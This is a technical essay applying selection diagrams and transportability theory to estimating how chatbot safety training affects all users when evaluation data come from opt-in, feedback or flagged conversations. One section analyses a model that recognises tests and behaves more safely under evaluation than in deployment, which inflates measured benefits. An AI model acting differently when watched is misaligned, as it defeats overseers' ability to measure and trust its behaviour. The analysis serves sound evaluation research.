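# Can the effect of safety training on all users be recovered from opt-in or flagged users? Selection diagrams and transportability

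## What is being asked, and the causal terms it needs

Transportability is a problem in causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies the effects of interventions. Researchers have measured an effect in one group of people and want to know the effect in another group, where they cannot repeat the experiment. Doctors face this problem when they read a drug trial whose volunteers were younger or healthier than their own patients. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, formalized the problem by introducing the selection diagram, a causal graph that marks where two populations may differ, and rules for working out from the graph whether an effect carries over.

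A chatbot developer trains its model to respond more safely and wants to know how much harm this prevents among all its users. But the conversations available for study come mostly from users who opted in, pressed a feedback button, or sent messages that an automated filter flagged.

In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, which it had retrained to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's safety documentation compares the 15 August version with the one launched on 3 October. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives two results for mental health conversations, with psychosis and mania as the main concern. On a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, the share of responses that met the company's standard rose from 27% to 92%, so failures fell by almost 90%. In real use, failures in challenging conversations fell by an estimated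 65%.

Neither figure is the effect on all users. The company chose the test conversations because they were likely to draw bad responses, and it warned that error rates on them do not represent average traffic. The 65% comes from real traffic, but the company was also expanding access to crisis hotlines and rerouting sensitive conversations to safer models, so the retraining may have caused only part of the improvement.

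Anthropic tested its Claude chatbot models on real conversations about suicide, self-harm and other mental health struggles that users had chosen to share through a feedback button. The models had to pick up these conversations partway through. Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately 36% of the time, and the later Opus 4.5 did so 91% of the time. Anthropic says this measures recovery from a conversation that has already gone wrong and does not show how Claude does from the start of one. People who press a feedback button during a crisis are also probably not typical of people in crisis, let alone of all users.

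*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) tells regulators that anyone who relies on an evaluation should be able to say which population it represents and why that population suits the intended use.

### Three quantities

Some notation helps separate quantities that safety reports tend to conflate. Let X=1 be the model after a given piece of safety training and X=0 the model before it. Let Y=1 mean that a response is harmful, and R=1 that a conversation is in the evaluation data. For any conversation, Y(1) is the outcome the trained model would produce and Y(0) the outcome the old model would.

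The *rate of harmful responses* is the share of responses that are harmful, for one model in one set of conversations. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that this rate depends on the model and also on how the testers try to draw out harm, the threat they have in mind, how they score responses and how they sample. A rate measured after training doesn't show whether training helped. A rate of 1.1% is an improvement if the old model would have produced 1.9% on the same conversations, but it is worse if the old model would have produced 0.9%.

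The *effect among evaluation users* is the average change that training makes in the conversations a developer can study, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | R=1]. The *effect in the deployment population* is the same average over everyone's conversations, E[Y(1) − Y(0)]. Statisticians call these the sample and population average treatment effects, or SATE and PATE.

An invented example shows how much they can differ. Conversations are either ordinary or at-risk, and users in at-risk conversations are less willing to let the developer read them. Within each kind, the conversations of users who opt in are just like those of users who do not.

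| Kind of conversation | Share of all use | Opt-in rate | Share of evaluation data | Harmful before | Harmful after | Effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 80% | 96% | 1% | 0.8% | −0.2 |
| At-risk | 10% | 30% | 4% | 10% | 4% | −6 |

The evaluation shares follow from the opt-in rates. Of all conversations, 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% are ordinary and in the data, 0.1 × 0.3 = 3% are at-risk and in the data, and 3 out of 75 is 4%. The two average effects are then:

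- among evaluation users: 0.96 × (−0.2) + 0.04 × (−6) = −0.432 points
- in the deployment population: 0.90 × (−0.2) + 0.10 × (−6) = −0.78 points

Every measurement in the evaluation data is correct, but the developer still reports little more than half of the benefit. The rates of harmful responses are also too low in the data, where they fall from 1.36% to 0.93%, compared with a fall from 1.9% to 1.12% in deployment.

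Papers define generalizability and transportability differently. Degtiar and Rose (2021), in *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability*, use "generalizability" when the people studied are a subset of the target population, as in the example, and "transportability" when at least some of them are outside it. *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (2018) uses "transportability" when the target population includes people who were not eligible for the study. Chatbot data raise both problems. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, studied ChatGPT users who allow their data to be used, and excluded business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with file attachments. Their data therefore omit people who could have been included but declined, as well as business accounts, which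 were not eligible.

### What randomization secures

Suppose the developer tosses a coin for each opted-in conversation to decide which model answers. Nothing about the user can influence the coin, so the two groups have roughly the same share of at-risk conversations and are roughly alike in every other trait, including unrecorded ones. Any difference in harm between them is due to the model or to chance.

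When a coin flip decides who gets a drug, the trial gives an unbiased estimate of the drug's average effect, even though nobody can observe its effect on a single patient, who either takes it or does not. (This is less of a problem with chatbots, since a developer can give both models the same opening and compare what comes next.) But *Rigour versus the need for evidential diversity* points out that the immediate conclusion concerns the average effect *for the study population*, and the coin flip does not affect how people came to be in that population.

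Imai, King and Stuart (2008), in *Misunderstandings between experimentalists and observationalists about causal inference*, made the point exact by splitting the error of an estimate in two. If D is the difference that the researcher observes between the treated and untreated halves of the sample, then

PATE − D = (PATE − SATE) + (SATE − D).

The term SATE − D is the error from imbalance between the halves, and random assignment makes it zero on average. The term PATE − SATE is the error from sample selection, and random assignment leaves it exactly where it was. For a sample of n out of a population of N,

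PATE − SATE = (N − n)/N × (NATE − SATE),

where NATE is the average effect among those outside the sample. In the invented example a quarter of conversations are outside. Because at-risk users opt out so often, 28% of those conversations are at-risk, and the average effect there is −1.824 points. The selection error is therefore 0.25 × (−1.824 + 0.432) = −0.348 points, which is the whole gap between −0.432 and −0.78. Collecting more data from the same opt-in pool would not shrink it. The developer would just learn the wrong number to more decimal places.

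Imai and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with two studies of breast cancer surgery. The US National Institutes of Health randomized 237 women between mastectomy and a less drastic operation, and all of them had to be willing and able to travel for follow-up visits. A government office later looked at about 5,000 patients from ordinary medical practice. That sample was far more representative, but doctors had chosen the operations, so the groups might have differed before surgery. The two studies' results agreed, which is decent evidence that the trial's finding held more widely. This check required records on women outside the trial, and a developer that is not allowed to read the conversations of users who opted out has no such records.

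### When selection biases an effect

The gap in the example arises because training does more for some conversations than for others. A characteristic on which the size of an effect depends is an *effect modifier*, and here the kind of conversation is one. Degtiar and Rose list what it takes for selection on people's characteristics to bias an average effect: the chance of entering the study varies, the effect varies, and the two are correlated. A little algebra on the definitions puts all of this in one line:

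SATE − PATE = Cov(R, Y(1) − Y(0)) / P(R=1).

The covariance on the right is zero if every conversation has the same chance of entering the sample or if training has the same effect in every conversation. Either condition is enough. Suppose training had cut harm by 0.2 percentage points in both kinds of conversation. The evaluation data would still understate the old model's harm rate, at 1.36% instead of 1.9%, but the estimated effect would be correct. So a sample that gives the wrong rate can still give the right effect, and showing that opted-in users are unusual does not by itself discredit a result.

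Selection can also make the effect look larger than it is. If a filter based only on users' messages selected 2% of ordinary conversations and 60% of at-risk ones for study, at-risk conversations would make up 77% of the data. The measured effect would be about −4.7 points, six times the effect in deployment.

How much do the effects of safety training vary in practice? The October 2025 update suggests quite a lot. On OpenAI's difficult test conversations, compliance rose by 65 points for psychosis, mania and similar problems, by 47 points for emotional reliance on the chatbot and by 14 points for suicide and self-harm. These are three test sets with different starting points, so some of the spread may come from how the company built them. In 2026 OpenAI reported on a different measure, giving the chatbot summaries of safety-relevant context. Safe responses improved by 52% in cases of possible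 harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm, while ordinary chats stayed about the same in quality. (Quality is a different outcome from harm, but it would be surprising if a safety measure did much for people asking about recipes.)

Whether an effect varies also depends on how one expresses it. If training halved the harm rate in both kinds of conversation, the relative effect would be constant while the effects in points were −0.5 and −5. A developer could then estimate the effect in deployment by multiplying the 50% by the old model's overall harm rate there, if that rate were known. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) covers the case where researchers know both the target population's make-up and its untreated outcome. Using the relative effect would not help in the invented example, because the relative cuts also differ, at 20% and 60%.

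Not every mismatch is serious. *Writing a discussion section* gives the example of a sample with a mean age of 54 drawn from a population with a mean age of 52. Even if age modifies the effect, a difference that small is unlikely to produce much bias. An opt-in rate of 30% against 80%, with effects that differ by a factor of thirty, is more likely to.

### Graphs, interventions and what data can settle

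Working out which differences matter requires some way of writing down what influences what. A *causal graph* has a node for each variable and an arrow for each direct influence. Behind the graph, Pearl and Bareinboim place a set of equations, one per variable, which give its value as a function of the variables with arrows into it and of background factors outside the model. The missing arrows carry the strong assumptions. With Z for the kind of conversation, the invented example has this graph:

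X → Y ← Z → R

The model (X) and the kind of conversation both influence harm, and the kind of conversation also influences opting in (R). There is no arrow from X to R because we assume that users choose their data settings without regard to which model they get.

Now suppose users choose their own model instead of having a coin decide. They choose the new model in half of ordinary conversations but only a tenth of at-risk ones, which adds an arrow from Z to X. The harm rate would be 0.87% in conversations with the new model and 2.5% in those with the old one. The new model would appear to reduce harm by 1.63 percentage points, when the true reduction is 0.78. Z is a *confounder*, a common cause of the treatment and the outcome.

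The *do-operator* distinguishes the two comparisons. P(Y=1 | X=1) is the harm rate among conversations that happened to involve the new model, while P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) is the rate if every conversation involved it. The operation do(X=1) replaces the equation that normally determines X with the constant 1, which removes every arrow into X. Assigning models by coin toss has much the same effect in practice. Without random assignment, a developer who has recorded Z can compare the models within each kind of conversation and average the results, weighted by the 90/10 split, which gives −0.78 again.

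Calendar time is a likely confounder in comparisons before and after a launch. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour in ChatGPT often varied more while a single model was deployed than between one model and the next, although changes to the chatbot's standing instructions made that analysis harder to interpret.

A *collider* is a variable with two arrows pointing into it along a path. According to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, a collider can cause bias if the analyst holds it fixed, whereas a confounder can cause bias if the analyst does not. Pearl and Bareinboim illustrate this with two independent coins. Among tosses with at least one tail, a head on one coin guarantees a tail on the other.

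User feedback can easily be a collider. Suppose a coin flip assigns the model and training has no effect on harm. With the old model, users send feedback on 1% of ordinary conversations and 5% of at-risk ones. The new model keeps mentioning helplines, which annoys users and raises both rates by four percentage points. At-risk conversations then make up 36% of the old model's feedback but only 17% of the new model's. If harm occurs in 1% of ordinary conversations and 10% of at-risk ones under both models, a developer who studies only conversations with feedback will see harm apparently fall from 4.2% to 2.5%. The comparison is wrong despite the random assignment because it includes only conversations with feedback, and feedback is a common effect of the model and the kind of conversation (X → R ← Z → Y).

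When the model influences who enters the data, it becomes unclear who the evaluation users are. Mathur and Shpitser (2024), in *Simple graphical rules for assessing selection bias*, discuss a workplace programme that reduces sick leave and also changes which employees stay with the company. One could estimate the programme's effect on today's employees, or compare sick leave between the staff the company would have with the programme and the staff it would have without it. The second comparison is strictly not a causal effect, because the two groups contain different people. The same ambiguity arises when users enter the data by pressing a button after reading the response, but mostly not when they enter through a data setting they chose long ago.

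The opt-in bias in the invented example involves no such collider, so an analyst who checks only for colliders would miss it. *Selection Bias Without Colliders* (2017) drew attention to this kind of bias, which can arise when the treatment has some effect and researchers restrict the data by a factor that merely helps predict the outcome.

*D-separation* is the rule for reading independence off a graph. Two variables are independent given the variables held fixed if every path between them is blocked. A path is blocked if it contains a fixed variable that is not a collider on that path, or a collider that is not fixed and has no fixed variable downstream of it. In the graph of the invented example, R and Y are connected by R ← Z → Y, and holding Z fixed blocks that path. So among at-risk conversations, knowing whether a user opted in does not help predict harm. X and R are independent when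 nothing is held fixed, because Y is a collider between them. But restricting the data to harmful responses holds Y fixed, and the model version becomes associated with opting in.

A causal quantity is *identifiable* if any two models that satisfy the assumptions and produce the same data give the quantity the same value. The deployment effect of −0.78 is identifiable from the opt-in data and the 90/10 split only because we assume that, within each kind of conversation, users who opt in are like those who do not.

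Without that assumption, a second world is possible. In it, some people in distress only hint at it, and they are exactly the people who opt out. The trained model misses the hints, so harmful responses stay at 10% in their conversations. The evaluation data are identical in both worlds, but the deployment effect in the second is 0.9 × (−0.2) + 0.03 × (−6) + 0.07 × 0 = −0.36 points. This is less than half the size of −0.78, and smaller even than the uncorrected −0.432. The developer could not tell which world this is by collecting more opted-in conversations. They would need some information about the people who opted out, or a defensible account of why they did.

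## Selection diagrams and the transport formula

An account of why people opt out is most useful when it can be used in a calculation. Pearl and Bareinboim complain that the literature on external validity consists mostly of "threats", meaning explanations of what may go wrong when a result is applied to a new population. They think this is partly because citing a threat makes a researcher look prudent, while stating an assumption invites attack, so researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". The warnings that OpenAI and Anthropic attach to their figures are threats in this sense. To apply such a figure to all users, a developer needs a statement of the conditions under which it carries over.

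### Drawing where two populations may differ

A selection diagram starts from an ordinary causal graph that both populations share, although the equations behind it may differ. The analyst adds an extra node S, called a *difference node*, with an arrow into a variable V whenever the equation for V might differ between the populations (f ≠ f*) or the distribution of the background factors that feed into V might differ (P(U) ≠ P*(U)). The star marks the target population, which here is everyone who uses the deployed model. Symbols without a star refer to the evaluation users.

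In the invented example, ordinary and at-risk conversations make up different shares of the two populations and nothing else differs. The selection diagram is

S → Z → Y ← X

with X for the model, Z for the kind of conversation and Y for harm.

By leaving out an arrow from S to Y, the analyst makes a strong assumption that harm comes about in the same way in both populations once the model and the kind of conversation are fixed. Data on evaluation users can't confirm this, no matter how much is collected. An analyst who wants to assume nothing can put a difference node on every variable, but then the experiment on evaluation users can't be used to learn about anyone else, and the developer has to estimate the effect from scratch in the target population.

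The word "might" in the definition matters because it requires you to draw a node even when you don't know whether a mechanism differs. This puts the burden of proof on whoever leaves a node out, which seems right for safety work. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) words the definition slightly differently, adding the node when a discrepancy exists.

A chatbot's diagram may need an arrow from S into Y even though the same model weights serve everybody. Shared weights keep the equation for Y the same, but the distribution of Y's background factors can still differ. These factors include everything about a conversation that influences harm and that Z does not record. In the possible world described earlier, some people only hint at their distress, and exactly those people opt out. Hinting is then more common outside the evaluation data, so the diagram needs S → Y. If the developer could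 record hinting as its own variable, the arrow from S would point to that variable instead of Y. Recording more about conversations can therefore turn a difference in how harm arises into a difference in the mix of conversations, which is much easier to correct.

Pearl and Bareinboim restrict their theory to differences that arise in nature, such as the ages of people in two cities, and set aside differences created by sampling people according to a criterion. The opt-in problem involves the second kind, because evaluation users are a sample of the deployment population. The diagram still works in the invented example because opting in depends only on the kind of conversation, so selection changes the distribution of Z and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. When people enter the data by reacting to a response, the diagram has to include the entry indicator R itself, with arrows into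 it.

### The rules and the derivation

Pearl's 1995 *do-calculus* has three rules for rewriting expressions that mix observations with interventions. Each rule applies only if two variables are independent in a version of the graph with some arrows removed. Let Y be the outcome, X a variable that someone sets, B another variable, and W whatever else the analyst holds fixed.

- Rule 1, dropping an observation: P(y | do(x), b, w) = P(y | do(x), w) if Y and B are independent given X and W in the graph without the arrows into X.
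- Rule 2, exchanging an action for an observation: P(y | do(x), do(b), w) = P(y | do(x), b, w) if Y and B are independent given X and W in the graph without the arrows into X and the arrows out of B.
- Rule 3, dropping an action: P(y | do(x), do(b), w) = P(y | do(x), w) if Y and B are independent given X and W in the graph without the arrows into X and the arrows into B. (If B is a set of variables, the arrows into any member that lies upstream of W stay in place.)

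Rule 1 allows an observation to be dropped when it carries no further information about the outcome. Rule 2 allows an intervention to be replaced by an observation when both would give the same result. It lets a developer compare models within each kind of conversation even when users chose their own model, because with the arrow X → Y removed, the only path left between X and Y is X ← Z → Y, and holding Z fixed blocks it. Rule 3 allows an intervention to be dropped when it has no effect on the outcome. For example, switching every user to the new model does not change what they came to talk about, so P(z | do(x)) = P(z).

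As Pearl explains, the aim in ordinary causal inference is to apply these rules until no do-operator remains, so that the analyst needs only passive observation. For transport, the aim is to separate the do-operator from S. The developer can then estimate terms that contain do but not S from the experiment already run on evaluation users, and terms that contain S but not do by observing the target population. A term with both would need an experiment in the target population, which the developer lacks.

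The separation works if the developer has recorded the right variables. A set of variables Z is *S-admissible* if Y is independent of the difference nodes given Z and X, in the selection diagram without the arrows into X. If, in addition, the model has no influence on Z, the derivation takes five lines:

1. P*(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x), s*), because moving to the deployment population means setting the difference node to its deployment value s*.
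2. = Σz P(y | do(x), z, s*) P(z | do(x), s*), by averaging over the values of Z.
3. = Σz P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x), s*), by Rule 1, because Z is S-admissible.
4. = Σz P(y | do(x), z) P(z | s*), by Rule 3, because the model does not influence Z.
5. = Σz P(y | do(x), z) P*(z), which is the same thing in the star notation.

The last line is the *transport formula*. It weights the harm rate for each kind of conversation in the experiment by how common that kind is in deployment. The third line depends on the missing arrow from S to Y. The others follow from the rules of probability and the fact that people decide what to talk about before the model responds.

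In the invented example, the path from S to Y runs through Z, and holding Z fixed blocks it, so Z is S-admissible. The formula then gives:

- with the new model: 0.9 × 0.8% + 0.1 × 4% = 1.12%
- with the old model: 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%

The difference is −0.78 percentage points, which matches the true effect in deployment. The evaluation data alone gave −0.432. The developer didn't need to know whether any response to an opted-out user was harmful, but did need the 90/10 split, which might come from an automated count of topics. Any error in that count would carry over to the estimate. For example, a classifier that found only half of the at-risk conversations in deployment would change the estimate to −0.49.

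Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that demographers have used this kind of reweighting, known as standardization, for about a century. They add a test for when it is correct.

The S-admissibility test is stricter than necessary when the developer needs only the *effect* of safety training, because it requires the harm *rates* within each kind of conversation to be the same in both populations. Suppose that, under either model, at-risk users who opt out get harmful responses two percentage points more often than other at-risk users. The formula would give the wrong harm rates, but the effect within at-risk conversations would still be −6 points and the overall effect of −0.78 points would still be right. Pearl and Bareinboim call their results a worst-case analysis because they allow every variable to modify the effect. They say that anyone willing to assume that some influences are additive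 can transport more.

### Why the data cannot choose the formula

Pearl and Bareinboim introduce the problem with a randomized trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply in New York, where people are older. If the trial recorded age and the cities differ only in age, the transport formula applies with age as Z. Suppose instead that the trial did not record age, and Z is language proficiency, which is correlated with age but does not affect the outcome. Proficiency also differs between the two cities, and whether to reweight by it depends on why it differs.

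Suppose the recorded variable is whether a chatbot user spells casually. In an invented experiment, 20% of evaluation users spell casually. Training cuts harm by three percentage points in these users' conversations and by one point in everyone else's. In deployment, 40% of users spell casually. The developer has no other data, and at least three explanations are consistent with these figures.

| What is going on | Selection diagram | True effect in deployment (points) |
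|---|---|---|
| The old model misread casual spelling, and training helped with that | S → spelling → harm | −1.8 |
| Training helps teenagers more; both populations are equally young, but more adults in deployment type on phones | S → spelling ← age → harm | −1.4 |
| Training helps teenagers more, and the deployment population is younger | S → age → harm, age → spelling | −2.3 |

The model also has an arrow into harm in each diagram. If spelling itself affects harm, it has the same role as age in the Los Angeles trial, and reweighting gives the correct answer, 0.4 × (−3) + 0.6 × (−1) = −1.8.

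In the phone explanation, training cuts harm by five points for teenagers and by one point for adults. Teenagers are 10% of both populations, and all of them write casually. They make up half of the casual writers among evaluation users, so the average reduction in that group is three points. In deployment, the extra casual writers are all adults. The true effect is 0.1 × (−5) + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.4, which is what the experiment showed before reweighting. The correct formula here is P*(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x)).

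Reweighting by spelling would make the estimate worse in that case. Spelling is a collider on the path S → spelling ← age → harm, and holding it fixed creates an association between population and age. A casual writer in deployment is less likely to be a teenager than a casual writer in the evaluation data. So it isn't safe for a developer to adjust for every recorded variable.

If the deployment population is younger, neither formula is right. If spelling habits at each age stay the same, teenagers would have to make up 32.5% of users for 40% of users to be casual writers, and the effect would be 0.325 × (−5) + 0.675 × (−1) = −2.3. The developer would have to record age to find this out.

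Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that transportability is a causal notion, not a statistical one. Any data that could arise if the recorded variable were a proxy could also arise if it mattered directly. Unlike trial doctors, though, chatbot developers can correct the spelling in a message, give both versions to the model, and see whether the response changes. They would then know whether spelling influences harm, but they would not learn any user's age.

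In the third example from Los Angeles, the variable is on the causal path, like a biomarker that a drug changes and that in turn affects a disease. For a chatbot, this could be conversation length. Suppose training makes the model more likely to suggest a break, long conversations go wrong more often than short ones, and evaluation users are more willing than other users to take a break when the model suggests one.

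| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate in short conversations | 1% | 0.5% |
| Harm rate in long conversations | 6% | 4% |
| Share of long conversations, evaluation users | 40% | 10% |
| Share of long conversations, deployment | 30% | 20% |

Among evaluation users, harm falls from 3% to 0.85%, an effect of −2.15 points. In deployment it falls from 2.5% to 1.2%, an effect of −1.3. The earlier transport formula gets this wrong, because it weights both models by the same overall mix of lengths. If half of all deployment conversations used each model, it would give about −0.88 and miss the benefit that comes from shortening conversations. The correct formula uses a separate mix for each model:

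P*(y | do(x)) = Σz P(y | do(x), z) P*(z | x)

The harm rates come from the experiment and the lengths from deployment, where a computer can count messages without anyone reading them. The formula requires that nothing confounds the relationship between the choice of model and length in deployment. Pearl and Bareinboim note that a second randomized experiment in the target population, measuring only the intermediate variable, would remove that requirement. They describe this as the costlier option, but it is probably cheap for a chatbot.

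The requirement that length be S-admissible is harder to meet. It fails if some unrecorded trait, such as the user's distress, makes conversations both longer and more prone to harm. Length is then a collider between the difference node and distress, and the formula fails for the same reason that reweighting by spelling did. Randomizing the model doesn't prevent this.

### What "not transportable" means

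In the phone explanation, the effect was the same in both populations. Pearl and Bareinboim call such an effect *directly transportable*, meaning that the experimental result applies without adjustment. An effect is also directly transportable if the difference node points only at X. For instance, opted-out users may be slower to switch to a new model, but the effect of the model does not depend on who would have chosen it.

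An effect is *trivially transportable* if we can compute it from the target population's own data, without the experiment. The simplest example is the diagram X → Y ← S, where the effect is transportable even though harm arises differently in the two populations. Nothing confounds the relationship between model and harm in the target population, so P*(y | do(x)) = P*(y | x), and we can compare the two models' harm rates there.

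This is little use to a developer who cannot read the conversations of users who opted out, because P*(y | x) describes harm in those conversations. The formal definition of transportability assumes that researchers can observe every variable in the target population, including the outcome, but cannot run experiments there. An effect can therefore be transportable under this definition even when the developer has no way to compute it. If an effect is not transportable even with all those observations, the developer cannot compute it with fewer.

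*A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) presents an algorithm that either finds a transport formula for an effect or shows that none exists. The algorithm splits the graph into groups of variables linked by unmeasured common causes, and splits the effect into one factor for each group. It then tries to transport each factor, either directly from the experiment or trivially from the target data. If it succeeds with all of them, it multiplies them together and returns a transport formula. If it fails with one, it returns the part of the graph responsible, called an *s-hedge*. Bareinboim and Pearl proved that an effect is transportable if and only if the diagram contains no s-hedge for it, and that the three rules of do-calculus, together with ordinary probability, are enough to derive every transport formula that exists.

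Proving that an effect is *not* transportable requires two models that fit the selection diagram but give different effects in the target population. The models must also match on everything the researchers could observe, which is the source population with and without interventions and the target population without them. A formula that uses only the available data would give the same answer for both models, so it can't be right for both.

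Bareinboim and Pearl's smallest example has a difference node pointing at Y and an unmeasured common cause of X and Y. In chatbot terms, suppose there are two equally common types of user, and when free to choose, one type always picks the old model and the other always picks the new one. In the source population, a response is harmful exactly when a user gets the model that the other type prefers, so a randomized experiment there finds 50% harm with either model. In the target population, where everyone chooses freely, every response is harmful. One causal model that would explain this reverses the source population's rule, so that harm occurs exactly when users get the model they prefer. Another says that every response in the target population is harmful, whichever model the user gets. Both fit all the data equally well, but if the developer put everyone in the target population on the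 new model, the harm rate would be 50% under the first and 100% under the second.

Such users are unrealistic, but a single pair of models is enough to show that no general formula exists, and the one chosen is easy to check. For an opt-in sample, the more realistic pair is the two worlds of the invented example, where the effects are −0.78 and −0.36. That pair doesn't need an unmeasured common cause, because the developer cannot see the target outcomes.

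A "not transportable" result also depends on how little the diagram assumes. It means that no formula works for every set of equations compatible with the arrows. A defensible stronger assumption, such as that training never makes any response worse, may still narrow the answer to a range.

### When the model recognizes a test

Differences in how harm arises can come from the model as well as from the users. If a model can detect that a conversation is a test, and behaves more carefully when it does, the mechanism for harm differs between the evaluation data and deployment. None of the papers on selection diagrams discusses this case, but the definition implies that a difference node must point at the outcome.

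Let T stand for the model's recognition that it is in a test. Artificial wording, missing history or an implausible scenario may prompt this recognition. These cues are more common in tests than in live use, so the relevant part of the diagram is S → T → Y. Safety training may also change how readily the model recognizes tests, which adds X → T.

Suppose the evaluation data show the same harm rates as in the invented example, but the new model behaves better under evaluation than in live use. Its live harm rate is 1% in ordinary conversations and 8% in at-risk ones, instead of 0.8% and 4%. The old model behaves the same in evaluation and live use. The transport formula still gives −0.78 points, but the true effect is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−2) = −0.2 points, about a quarter of the estimate.

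The path from S to Y runs through the model's recognition of the test, and no fact about a user's age, topic or state of mind lies on that path. Matching the evaluation conversations to deployment on all such facts would therefore leave the estimate at −0.78.

Holding T fixed would block the path. A developer who could identify the test conversations that the model took for real ones could reweight the harm rates from those conversations, provided that deployed models never mistake live users for tests. The developer would need a reliable measure of T, but a model's written reasoning may not mention everything that influences its response. There would also have to be enough unrecognized tests of every kind. Whatever makes a test hard to recognize, such as a subtle or mild request, may also make harm less likely. If it does, and the developer hasn't recorded that feature, holding T fixed introduces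 a new bias because T is a collider.

The alternative is to remove the difference between testing and deployment by testing on conversations taken from deployment. Researchers have to measure how often models can still tell the two apart.

A model's recognition that it is being tested does not bias the estimated effect if it lowers harm by the same number of points under the old and new models. The estimate is biased when training changes the model's behavior more in tests than elsewhere, which is also the case a safety evaluation most needs to detect.

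Applications of this theory to language models are still mostly proposals. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) discusses model editing, which changes a specific behaviour or piece of knowledge in a trained model. Edits often fail to generalize, and some stop working when a user paraphrases the prompt. The paper argues that such failures are predictable consequences of unexamined transportability assumptions. But it lists as an open research question whether the criteria can predict, before anyone makes an edit, which prompts the edit should carry over to. Safety training is a much broader change than a single edit, so there is little reason to think this question is easier to answer for safety training.

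### Working with several samples, or without a known diagram

Developers usually have more than one sample: opted-in conversations, feedback, flagged messages, and purpose-built tests. Pearl criticizes the habit of averaging the results of such studies, since an average of several wrong answers need not be close to the right one. It is better to break the target effect into parts and take each part from a study that can supply it. Opted-in users might provide the harm rates for ordinary conversations, while a separate study of volunteers in crisis might provide the rates for at-risk ones. Pearl and Bareinboim report that this can succeed even when no single study would be enough. However, each study needs its own selection diagram, so developers have more missing arrows to defend.

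Everything up to this point assumes that somebody can draw the diagram. Lelova, Cooper and Triantafillou (2026), in *Transportability without Graphs*, propose a way to find suitable variables when nobody can. They look for a set Z that is S-admissible and also removes all confounding between treatment and outcome in the target population. For such a set,

P(y | do(x), z) = P*(y | x, z)

The left side comes from the experiment and the right side from observational data on the target population, so one can check whether they match. For each candidate set, the method computes how well the target data predict the experimental results, and it searches for the set that predicts them best. If no set is convincing, it returns no estimate. This happens in some cases where the transport formula would have worked, because a set can be S-admissible without removing the confounding.

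Instead of using a diagram, the method assumes that errors do not cancel. If confounding in the target population exactly offset the difference between populations, the two sides would match for a set that is neither S-admissible nor free of confounding. The method also requires every combination of variables to have some chance of occurring, and it requires outcomes from the target population. This last requirement is the obstacle for an opt-in sample, because a developer who had outcomes for opted-out users would have much less of a problem to begin with. The paper leaves sample selection bias, such as that produced by strict entry criteria in clinical trials, to future work.

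Their tests on partly synthetic data suggest that the method is less reliable when the extra bias affects only a small subgroup. Using records from an email marketing experiment with about 64,000 customers, they altered the outcomes of treated customers in the observational data, with an extra shift for some subgroups, so that no valid set existed. When the subgroup with the extra shift made up 29% of customers, the method correctly rejected the full set of variables in all 20 runs, even with 50 experimental records. When it made up 15%, the method rejected the set in 5 of 20 runs with 50 records and in 10 of 20 with 1,000. At its strictest settings, a rival test designed to find small biased subgroups found them in all 20 runs at every sample size from 300 records up. At-risk conversations are likely to be a small subgroup too, so a developer who relied on the overall match could easily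 miss a difference confined to them.

*Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Giampouras et al., 2026) addresses cases where the do-calculus returns no formula, or where there are no target data to put into one. The aim is to find a single map that converts the source population's behaviour under every relevant intervention into the target population's. This draws on the theory of causal abstraction, which studies when one causal model faithfully represents another. An exact map transports all the effects at once, but it may not exist even when each effect is transportable separately. The paper calls this the compatibility gap. When there is no exact map, the method finds the best approximate one and uses its error to calculate an interval for the effect.

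The interval depends on new assumptions that the analyst has a trustworthy causal model of the source population, knows which mechanisms differ in the target, and can limit how far they differ. The calculations also assume linear equations with additive noise. On synthetic data and one real ecological dataset, the intervals contained the true value whenever the limit was large enough to include the actual difference. In some cases the general interval was too wide to be informative, and only a version in which the analyst specified the direction and size of the expected shift was useful. Harmful responses are rare, yes-or-no events, which linear equations describe poorly. For an opt-in sample, someone would have to set the limit by judging how differently a model behaves with people whose conversations nobody has read.

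## Recovering an effect when users opt in or are flagged

Evaluation users are part of the deployment population, and they differ from other users in how their conversations reached the developer. Pearl and Bareinboim leave this problem, known as *sampling selection bias*, to a parallel body of work on whether an effect is *recoverable*. An effect is recoverable if researchers can compute it for the whole population from selected data, given the causal graph and any unselected data they have. The main papers on recoverability use examples from medicine and economics, so any conclusion about safety training has to come from applying their general theorems.

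### Arrows into R and arrows out of S

In the graphs for this problem, the entry indicator R has only incoming arrows, one from each thing that influences entry, while a difference node has only outgoing arrows. Hünermund and Bareinboim (2019), in *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics*, cover both kinds of graph and point out that the tests are similar. The analyst looks for recorded variables that separate the outcome from R in the first kind of graph, and from the difference node in the second.

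An analyst can redraw one diagram as the other when entry and harm are connected only through recorded facts about the conversation that were fixed before the model responded. The invented opt-in example meets this condition, so redrawing Z → R as S → Z gives the same effect of −0.78 points.

With several causes of entry, the redrawing needs more care, because looking only at conversations with R=1 can make those causes depend on each other. Suppose a developer studies every conversation that a user opted to share or that a filter flagged, and that, unlike in the earlier example, people in crisis opt in as often as everyone else. The filter flags 60% of at-risk conversations and 2% of ordinary ones. Among the opted-in conversations, 10% are at-risk, as in deployment. The other conversations are in the pool only because the filter flagged them, and 77% of them are at-risk. At-risk conversations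 in the pool are therefore less likely to be opted-in, entirely because of how the developer assembled the pool (R is a collider), but the developer might conclude that people in crisis avoid sharing their data. *A potential outcomes approach to selection bias* (2020) describes associations of this kind, which exist among the people studied but not among everyone eligible.

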